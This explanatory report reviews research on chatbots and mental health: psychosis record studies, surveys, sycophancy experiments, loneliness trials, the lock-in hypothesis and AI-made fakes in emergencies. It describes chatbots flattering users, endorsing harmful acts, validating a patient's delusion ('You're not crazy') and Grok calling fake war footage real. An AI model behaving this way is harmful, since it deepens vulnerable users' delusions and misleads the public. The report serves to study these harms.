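It is hard to tell from a doctor's notes whether a chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier. A doctor who writes that a patient was well until March relies on what the patient and family noticed, and early symptoms are easy to miss. Families may also reinterpret ordinary moodiness as a symptom once they know the patient became ill. The rating system has not been clinically validated, and with only three catalyst cases, reclassifying one or two would change the result considerably.

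### What the comparison groups can show

The other 45 patients served as comparisons. Seventeen had used a chatbot neutrally, for example to find recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used it. According to *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), a Russian account of the study, 17.6% of the neutral users and 28.5% of those with delusions about AI were in a first episode of psychosis. Both shares were statistically significantly lower than the 60.7% in the AI psychosis group. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger and more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, which doctors use when they can't yet name the disorder.

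All 73 patients had a psychotic disorder, so the comparison cannot show whether people who use chatbots become psychotic more often than people who don't. That would require a comparison group without psychosis. Suppose 60% of patients in a first episode had used a chatbot heavily. That would be alarming if only 20% of healthy people of the same age had, but unremarkable if 60% of them had too.

The comparison does suggest that, among psychotic patients, those in a first episode are more likely to have a harmful experience with a chatbot. But the difference could also come from how chatbot use gets recorded. A doctor who meets a newly psychotic patient will probably ask what has changed recently, and may hear about a chatbot. Someone with a long-standing illness has more appointments at which harmless use, such as asking for recipes, might be noted, which would raise the share of long-term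 patients in the neutral group. The groups did not differ significantly in earlier psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, but with so few patients the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### Why the timing does not show cause

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. The study covered about 40 months, 23 of them after the release. If the cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have come after the release, so 24 seems high.

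But chatbot use also grew a lot over the same period. If the number of users had risen in a straight line from zero and the risk per user had stayed the same, about 23 of the 28 cases would still have come after the release. Doctors also became more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer once newspapers began reporting such cases in 2025. Some patients may not have been using GPT-4o at all, since "ChatGPT" was the matching search term for only 15 of them.

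A fairer test of sycophancy's effect would check whether cases rose around the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, and fell after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. The Vanderbilt study recorded about one case a month after May 2024, far too few to show either change, and it ended only two months after the model was removed.

### The Danish records

In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard looked for harm of any kind, not only psychosis. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that they searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients whom one region's psychiatric services treated between September 2022 and June 2025. Their search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, such as "ChatGBT", that ChatGPT had suggested at their request. They found 181 notes on 126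 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

They found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. Six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five used chatbots to fixate on calories, which aggravated an eating disorder. In a few others, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder seemed to get worse.

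Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or finding company when they were lonely. Twenty more used them for practical tasks. Psychiatrists have more reason to record a worsened delusion than relief from loneliness, and one bad episode can outweigh many good ones, so comparing the counts of 38 and 32 doesn't show whether chatbots did more harm or good.

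The 11 patients with worsened delusions are about 0.02% of the Danish total, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%, although the two teams used different definitions and search terms. Both figures probably understate the problem among patients. Doctors in the Danish service do not routinely ask about chatbots, so a case entered the notes only if the patient mentioned one. The search also missed patients whose doctors had named another company's product. Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg", though nobody knows how many cases were missed. Such records also leave out people who never see a psychiatrist, as Allan Brooks apparently did not during his three weeks with ChatGPT.

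Notes can also make chatbots look more harmful than they are. The Danish researchers acknowledge that a patient's condition might have worsened just as much without a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in the number of notes that describe possible harm, but growing use and growing awareness could produce the same increase. Østergaard and Sheffield both want psychiatrists to ask their patients about chatbots. If psychiatrists do, recorded cases will rise even if the true number stays the same.

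### Young adults who may be at risk

People at risk of psychosis seem to use chatbots more heavily than their peers. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analysed responses from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, surveyed in July 2025. They completed a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as fleeting hallucinations or odd beliefs, and how distressing they found them. A total distress score of 20 or more counted as elevated risk, and 28% reached it. A high score means only that a clinical examination is more likely to find a real risk, and very few of these people will become psychotic in any given year.

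Risk scores were about the same whether or not someone had ever used generative AI. But among the 846 people who had, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group. The elevated-risk group did not report longer sessions, but more of them started six or more conversations a day. In that group, 46.5% regarded the AI as a therapist, compared with 22.0% of the low-risk group, and just over half thought of it as a friend.

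Some of the answers resemble the delusions in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. About 17% of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI gives them facts about how people are working to harm them, compared with 3.1% of the others. In the elevated-risk group, 24.1% also agreed that AI helps them make sense of secret messages meant only for them, compared with 6.9% of the others.

These questions partly measure the same thing as the risk questionnaire. Generally suspicious people are likely to give suspicious answers about AI too, so some correlation would appear even if chatbots had no effect. The 6.9% is also surprisingly high for people at low risk, which suggests that some participants read the question loosely or clicked without much thought. Buck and Maheux removed participants who failed an attention check, but such checks do not catch every careless answer.

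Because the survey took place at a single time, it cannot show whether symptoms lead to heavy use or heavy use leads to symptoms. Loneliness could also increase both. In any of these cases, people vulnerable to psychosis are overrepresented among chatbots' heaviest users. Chatbot makers may therefore misjudge how replies affect these users if they rely on how replies affect an average user.

### A woman with no earlier psychosis

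A detailed case can show the order of events better than a survey can. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional in California. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, but she had never been psychotic or manic. She also had a good understanding of how language models work.

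After 36 hours on call without enough sleep, she began using GPT-4o for various tasks, including finding out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night pressing the chatbot for information and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace her brother, but it also produced a long list of his supposed digital traces and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

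Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and speaking rapidly, with the delusion that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. The delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

The lead author, Joseph Pierre, told Live Science that the idea first appeared during the night with the chatbot and had no precursor, according to Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie*. The chat logs support his view that the chatbot helped form the delusion, but they cannot show that the woman would have stayed well without it, since lack of sleep and stimulants can also cause psychosis or mania. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, thought the chatbot was probably not the only cause.

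After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to using ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a journey, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. This time the delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that the chatbot's role could therefore have been coincidental.

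When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a side effect, they may stop it, see whether the patient recovers, and sometimes cautiously try it again. Ms A's relapse resembles such a test, but it can't isolate the chatbot's effect, because when she went back to the chatbot she was also taking the stimulant again, short of sleep and no longer taking the antipsychotic. The relapse is also consistent with the chatbot having helped to create the delusion the first time and her memory of it supplying the content the second time.

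Other reports describe a smaller role for the chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several influences on their patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline, but not as the main cause of the illness.

### Older delusions about machines

Long before chatbots, patients believed that a radio was broadcasting their thoughts or that a newsreader was speaking to them in code. Pierre and colleagues point out that technological themes have become common in delusions. Some AI-associated delusions might therefore reflect only how familiar chatbots have become, and the recent press coverage might be a kind of moral panic.

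In the Vanderbilt records, 34 of the 73 patients had delusions that fit this older pattern. Of these, 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, and for the other six, the chatbot was mainly the object of the delusion. But some of the 28 may have used a chatbot without telling their doctor, in which case it could have played a larger part.

Unlike a television, a chatbot writes something new in response to what a person has just told it, and that difference could matter a great deal. A newsreader reads the same bulletin whatever a viewer believes about her. The internet is somewhere in between, because a worried person can search for pages that support his fears and find other people who share them, but those pages existed before he searched and were written by people who knew nothing about him. In Pharmaceutical Technology's *AI psychosis co-creating delusions with technology*,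 Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, describes the change as a move from delusions about technology to delusions with technology.

Unlike a television, a chatbot answers back. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot could worsen a delusion, but it does not show how often one does. It also means that even if older technologies such as television did not make people psychotic, we can infer little from that about chatbots.

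### What psychiatrists disagree about

Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He now considers them risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, though knowledge is still limited. Such caution can be sound even if nobody has proved that chatbots cause harm, because asking a patient about chatbot use takes a minute and missing a worsening delusion may lead to a hospital admission. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes his call for better evidence, starting with case reports from clinics.

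Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues take a similar view of the risk in their Lancet Psychiatry review, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, but are more explicit about what remains unknown. They think chatbots can validate or amplify delusional and grandiose ideas, especially in users who are already vulnerable, but consider it unclear whether this can cause a new psychosis in someone with no earlier vulnerability. They examined 20 media reports because no clinical reports had appeared when Morrin began, though he and a colleague had already met patients whose delusions a chatbot had confirmed. Journalists tend to choose dramatic cases, and a family's statement that someone had no psychiatric history is not a clinical assessment.

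According to Știrile ProTV, Morrin prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis" because no evidence yet connects chatbots with hallucinations or disorganised thought. Ms A's case complicates this argument because she arrived at the hospital in a disorganised state, though her doctors thought she might have had a manic episode, which could explain the disorganisation without ChatGPT.

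*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, uses "AI-associated psychosis" to describe events that occur close together in time, not an established diagnosis. According to the review, existing reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The label also obscures whether a chatbot amplifies a delusion, helps trigger one, or is what the delusion is about, and these differences matter for treatment. For example, a patient with a delusion about ChatGPT may never have used it, in which case taking away his phone would achieve little.

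John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Harvard teaching hospital, doubts that there is a wave of chatbot-related psychosis. In Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he says the news coverage led him to expect many such patients at his clinic, but they never came. He and two colleagues have proposed sorting the cases by the role the chatbot plays.

His experience can be reconciled with Vanderbilt's, because a large medical centre can find a real cluster while most psychiatrists see nothing unusual. At one case in 7,700 patients, a clinic that treated 2,000 people over the same period would have about a 77% chance of seeing none. Even if doctors had recorded only one case in five, the clinic would have seen just one or two.

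### How to detect a rise in new psychosis

Neither record study measured whether psychosis has become more common since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because both searched only for notes that mentioned AI. They therefore can't show whether more people are becoming ill, or whether the same number are and some of them now use chatbots. A national register that counts every first diagnosis could address this question, but it would probably miss a small effect.

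At a rate of about 25 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, a country of six million would have 1,500 new cases annually, and chance alone would move that number by up to 75 in most years. If half the population used chatbots and these caused one extra case a year per 100,000 users, there would be 30 more cases, too few to distinguish from chance variation. In a country of 300 million, the same effect would add 1,500 cases to 75,000, more than chance would explain. But changes in cannabis use, or in how readily doctors diagnose psychosis, could easily produce the same 2% rise.

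Researchers could get better evidence on whether chatbots cause psychosis by comparing the chatbot use of newly psychotic patients with that of healthy people of the same age and area, using account records instead of memory. The records would have to begin well before the first symptoms, or researchers could mistake heavy use by someone already becoming ill for a cause of the illness.

Random assignment removes that problem, because the early stages of illness cannot influence which chatbot a person gets. Companies already assign versions at random when they run A/B tests, so in principle they could link the results to medical records, with users' consent. But by a standard calculation, detecting an effect as small as one extra case per 100,000 users a year would require following about 40 million people in each group for a year.

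A trial among people at high clinical risk could be far smaller. Giving them a chatbot designed to flatter would be unethical, but researchers could offer a less sycophantic version to half of those who already use a chatbot. If 15% of those using the ordinary version and 10% of those offered the other became psychotic during the trial, about 700 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 15% and 10% are invented, and detecting a smaller difference would take more people. This trial would measure how sycophancy affects people at risk, but it could not show whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in people who were never at risk.

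## Does everyday chatbot use change how ordinary people judge and relate?

Most people who use a chatbot will never have a delusion involving it, but many ask it about ordinary life. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. Such advice might leave them slightly surer that they are right, or slightly less inclined to make up after a quarrel. These changes would not send anyone to a psychiatrist, so they would not appear in hospital records.

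### How a small shift adds up

Many psychological traits roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most people near the average and few far from it. The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread, and about 2.3% of them score more than two standard deviations above average. Suppose chatbots made everyone 0.1 standard deviations more stubborn in quarrels. Nobody would notice such a change in a friend; the equivalent change in men's height would be about seven millimetres. But 2.9% of people would now be above that original threshold, adding about 6 million very stubborn people per billion.

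The proportional increase is greater further from the mean. The same shift raises the share beyond two standard deviations by 26% and the share beyond three by 38%.

This calculation assumes that the trait follows the bell curve even at its extremes, that everyone shifts by the same amount in the same direction, that the spread stays the same and that the change lasts. If chatbots also narrowed the spread by 5%, for instance by moderating people with unusual attitudes, that would exactly cancel the increase. If two-thirds of people did not change and the rest moved by 0.3 standard deviations, the average shift would be the same, but about 7 million more people per billion would pass the mark. If the people near the mark did not change, hardly anyone new would pass it. At the other end of the curve, the original shift would mean that about 5 million fewer people give in unusually easily, and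 some of those who changed might be better off.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do. They gave 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 11,587 prompts from three collections. A language model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed it 39% of the time, and the models did so "48% more" on average. The paper reports its other gaps in percentage points, so this seems to mean that the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time.

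Another collection came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts where the vote had gone against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In an example from The Decoder, a visitor had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins. The remaining collection described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models' endorsement rate was 47%.

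The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Even an impartial adviser would sometimes disagree with those users, so sycophancy may not explain the whole 51%. But the finding held when the researchers used paid crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline instead.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

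In the live chats, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair things. The published margins of error imply gaps of about 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations, well above the 0.1 in the example. The imagined conflicts produced larger gaps, of 1.5 to 2 points for being right and 1 to 1.5 for repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with an approving one.

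The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the reason. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to either judgment. Neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply, although they trusted a supposed human more than a machine. Participants also rated the approving replies higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

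These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. The 1.04-point difference could therefore come mainly from disapproving chatbots making people doubt themselves. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. They measured the effects immediately afterwards, and mostly measured intentions rather than behaviour. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some participants who were unwilling to apologise may not have been at fault.

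Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who used no chatbot, and found that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot made opinions less divided. Their participants liked a more sycophantic version less, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the more sycophantic chatbot. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone deciding how to invest wants good information, but someone describing a fight with a sister may want support, especially if the alternative is a chatbot that blames him.

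*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks. The researchers conclude that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. This finding is about how people feel about their relationships, and they may still see their friends as often as before.

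### Trials of loneliness and dependence

People can also come to rely on a chatbot for company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or speak to the chatbot, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything at all. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

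The trial can show the effects only of what it assigned, and it did not assign how many minutes people spent with the chatbot. If lonely participants used it for 20 minutes a day and the others for five, the heavy users would be lonelier at the end even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's loneliness. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

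*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested that directly by assigning 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

Guingrich and Graziano did find that the Replika users who most wanted company tended to attribute more human qualities to the chatbot, and that those who did reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The impact measure ignored direction, so a person who thought Replika had greatly helped a friendship scored the same as one who thought it had greatly harmed one. The study also didn't assign people to want company or to see the chatbot as human, so it can't show that either caused the reported impact.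 The pattern suggests who might be most affected, but not whether they would benefit.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. It did not make students lonelier, but if they had used it instead of texting someone, they would have missed that benefit.

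*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports the most precise of these results. The study used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make a chatbot seek or avoid a relationship with its user. After a month, the relationship-seeking version had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). It made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations, but this effect faded with repeated use.

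That interval excludes a drop of 0.1 standard deviations in emotional health, at least within a month and between two versions of a chatbot. A smaller drop is still possible, and if everyone moved by 0.05, about 2.8 million more people per billion would pass the two-deviation mark. The smaller trials exclude much less. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1. With about 90 or 100 in each group, as in the Replika and British Columbia trials, the shift would have to be about 0.4 to have the same chance of being detected. Measuring people before and after makes a trial more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a shift of 0.1 with groups that small.

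All these trials also assigned people individually, so, like the tests of the invented Indulging Advice Bot, they could not detect an effect that appears only when whole groups of friends use the same chatbot.

### A year with a companion

Many people have used companion chatbots for longer than any trial has lasted. The evidence for longer periods comes from people who chose to use chatbots rather than being assigned to. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other invented personas, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavy use tended to persist. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described at least part of that use as companionship rose from 173 to 217.

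Participants who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. The estimated effect is tiny, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use.

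The order of events is also uncertain, because the same follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being. A person who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and then started talking to a chatbot more. Intensity of chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers allowed for earlier well-being and later use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and those who dropped out may have fared differently from those who stayed.

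The laboratory behind the British Columbia trial also surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. According to 404 Media, people who reported more chatbot use were lonelier. This agrees with the results from Character.AI and with the heavy users in the MIT trial, but lonely people seek out companion chatbots, which could explain all three findings. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, markedly more than among comparable students. Zhang and colleagues also cite several studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard. The randomised trials here give little sign of lasting harm or benefit, and none lasted longer than a month.

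### When models learn from people who learned from models

Chatbots might also change what a population believes through a feedback loop in their training. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn a belief from people, repeat it to others with an air of authority, and then learn it again from those people's messages. Each round makes the belief look better supported, although nobody has added evidence. Lock-in is the end state, in which one belief dominates, alternatives nearly vanish and new evidence hardly matters.

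Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all estimating an unknown quantity. At each step, the users make fresh measurements with some random error and tell the AI what they now believe. The AI combines these beliefs, giving each user a weight λ₁, and announces the result. The users then combine that result with their own measurements, giving the AI a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting a source's stated certainty fully, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold.

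The users' mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier opinions. They count those opinions twice and report greater confidence to the AI, which passes it back to them. Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the confidence already in circulation by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by two weights, one for users' trust in the AI and one for the AI's trust in users. If this product is less than one, the influence of early opinions fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is greater than one, that influence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the earliest opinions swamp everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never settles on the true value. With 100 users and both weights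 at 0.1, the product is exactly one, so slightly more trust on either side would keep the group from settling on the truth.

With a billion users, almost any trust in the AI would cause lock-in, but only if the AI gives each person the same weight however large the crowd is. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as a single trusted expert, (N − 1) × λ₁ would be 1, and lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI more than their own evidence (λ₂ > 1).

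The proof also counts any estimate that isn't exactly right as false, so an estimate that stops improving will almost always be false, though it may be very nearly right. If many users start with independent errors, most of those errors cancel out when the AI combines them, so in this model a large population would usually lock in a belief close to the truth. For it to lock in a seriously false belief, most people would have to share an error from the start, or the AI would have to introduce one. The model leaves out shared errors, which are common in real life.

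Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with differing opinions on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who read all the opinions and shared a summary with the group, after which each character revised their view. On all four questions tested, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. However, no humans took part, and neither the expert nor the characters received new evidence that could have corrected them.

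The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. Software arranged the concepts in these conversations into a tree, from broad subjects to narrow ones, and the researchers measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. Their main test covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall faster after OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on newer human data.

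On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes with data. But over the whole year, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also examined the most active 1% of users separately, to check that the drop did not simply come from different people joining the site. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

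The measure also tracks what people talk about, while the hypothesis is about what they believe. A thousand users who argue for and against abortion would count as less diverse than a thousand who ask about abortion, taxes and prayer, even if the second group agreed about everything. A new version of the chatbot that was better at one kind of task could attract more messages about that task without changing what anyone believes.

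Lock-in and sycophancy would also affect a population differently, because a sycophantic chatbot supports opposite opinions in different people, while lock-in occurs only if the chatbot gives everyone much the same answer. Qiu and colleagues expect that personalised chatbots would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

They suggest that outside researchers could test part of the hypothesis with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users. That would show how the replies change people's beliefs, but not how those beliefs then enter the next model. To test the full loop, a company would have to train two versions of a model, one with its users' recent conversations and one without. It would then have to give each version to a separate group for long enough to see whether opinions became more alike in the group using the first version.

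## Can AI-made content confuse a whole public?

A fake picture or an invented news report can reach a large public within an hour, and is most likely to mislead people in an emergency. Just after an explosion or an earthquake, people want news, but the officials and reporters who normally supply it are still finding out what happened. Some people also have to act straight away, by leaving the coast, selling shares or stopping a train. Even if a newsroom checks a photograph within three hours, that is too late to help a family deciding whether to drive inland.

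A real emergency also makes a fake more believable, because the fake can show something people already fear has happened. A picture of a collapsed bridge, for example, would look less odd an hour after an earthquake than on an ordinary evening.

### A fake explosion at the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a building spread with the claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), it appeared first on Facebook and then on Twitter accounts with millions of followers, including those of the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge. One verified account, "Bloomberg Feed", posed as part of the Bloomberg news agency. OODA Loop reports that the Indian broadcaster Republic passed the claim to its 2.8 million followers. BusinessToday (2023) reported that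 two tweets alone drew more than half a million views within a few hours.

Just after 10 a.m., the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3%. It recovered quickly once news spread that the picture was a hoax. The Pentagon's protection agency and the local fire department said in a joint statement that there had been no explosion (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). RT and Republic deleted their posts.

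Snopes says only that the picture may have caused the fall in share prices. Prices often move by a few tenths of a percent in a morning for no clear reason, but the timing of both the fall and the recovery fits. Traders also did not have to believe the picture to sell. If bad news is true, traders who wait to sell lose the most, so it can be sensible to sell first and check afterwards. The hoax was unusually easy to refute, because anyone near the Pentagon could see that nothing had happened.

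### A bridge in Lancaster

A small earthquake shook north-west England on the night of 3 December 2025, causing no reported damage. A photograph soon spread that appeared to show part of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster in ruins. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of the picture at about 12.30 a.m., stopped trains from crossing and sent a team to inspect the bridge. Flaminia Luck of the radio station LBC reported that the line fully reopened at about 2 a.m. 1News (2025) reported that the stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, and that Network Rail asked people to think before making or sharing hoax photographs.

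Few passengers noticed, because most trains at that hour were freight or slow-running sleepers that could make up the time, the railway expert Tony Miles explained in a BBC report that defrost quoted on a forum. He thought the bigger problem was the inspection team's lost time, which could affect its work for days.

Network Rail's staff may never have believed the picture. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), they treated it like any other unconfirmed report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing the line for 90 minutes costs £50,000 and letting a train onto a broken bridge costs £50 million. Closing the line is the right decision if the chance that the picture is real is above one in 1,000, so a controller who is 99% sure the picture is fake should still stop the trains. A hoaxer therefore only needs to make staff think the picture might be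 real, and better fact-checking would help only if it could be done within minutes.

By the same calculation, if such hoaxes became so common that controllers received 10,000 fake pictures for every genuine one, the sensible policy would be to ignore pictures altogether. Trains would then keep running even if the bridge had really fallen.

AI's role is uncertain. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, reported that nobody had yet verified the image's origin and that AI was only suspected. A skilled person with ordinary editing software could have made something similar, but an image generator lets almost anyone do it in the hours after an earthquake, when such a picture has the most effect.

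*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists similar episodes up to July 2026, including false pictures of airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport. Authorities in Chongqing, China, detained someone for publishing a fake video of a bridge collapse, although the post labelled it as AI-made.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war soon produced far more synthetic media than either of these hoaxes. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-made images and videos. His comment appears in *AI on the frontlines*, an article from the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. His colleague Thomas Copeland reported that false videos and satellite images of the war had together drawn hundreds of millions of views. According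 to *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict* (Kanchwala, 2026), the New York Times identified more than 110 separate AI-made posts in two weeks.

A fake video of missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in about 300 posts and was shared tens of thousands of times, according to Geo News' *Fake Iran war videos amass millions of views as AI misinformation explodes*. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the same video had tens of millions of views. Both outlets were summarising BBC Verify's work, so the size of the audience is uncertain. While people in Dubai feared real missile and drone attacks, another fake showed the city's tallest tower, the Burj Khalifa, on fire.

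Nobody knows how many viewers believed these videos, but some clearly did not. A clip of Israeli soldiers weeping behind a wall drew more than 1.6 million views, though commenters pointed out inconsistent uniforms and firearms, according to Xinhua's *Concerns rise as AI blurs line between real, fake content*. Other people were unsure and asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Geo News reports that Grok often told them that AI-made footage was real. These people had not yet been deceived when they asked, so the chatbot may have done more than the video to create the false belief.

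Journalists corrected the fakes one at a time. The German public broadcaster ZDF exposed the weeping soldiers as fake partly because a flag patch on one uniform vanished between scenes. Detection software was less dependable, and the company Hive's detector rated a genuine video of Israel's prime minister in a café as more than 95% likely to be AI-made, according to iAfrica's *AI-Generated Misinformation Reaches Unprecedented Levels Amid U.S.-Israel-Iran Conflict*. Reuters confirmed the video was real by matching the background to other footage of the café.

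Professionals can also fail to notice a fake. Shortly before the war, ZDF recalled and then dismissed a New York correspondent whose report on an American immigration operation contained AI-made footage. The watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was visible in the corner.

Governments and state media made some of the war's fakes, but creators also made them because popular posts earn money. X responded by suspending creators from its payment scheme if they posted AI-made war videos without a label. A rule like this doesn't deter governments, which don't depend on the payments.

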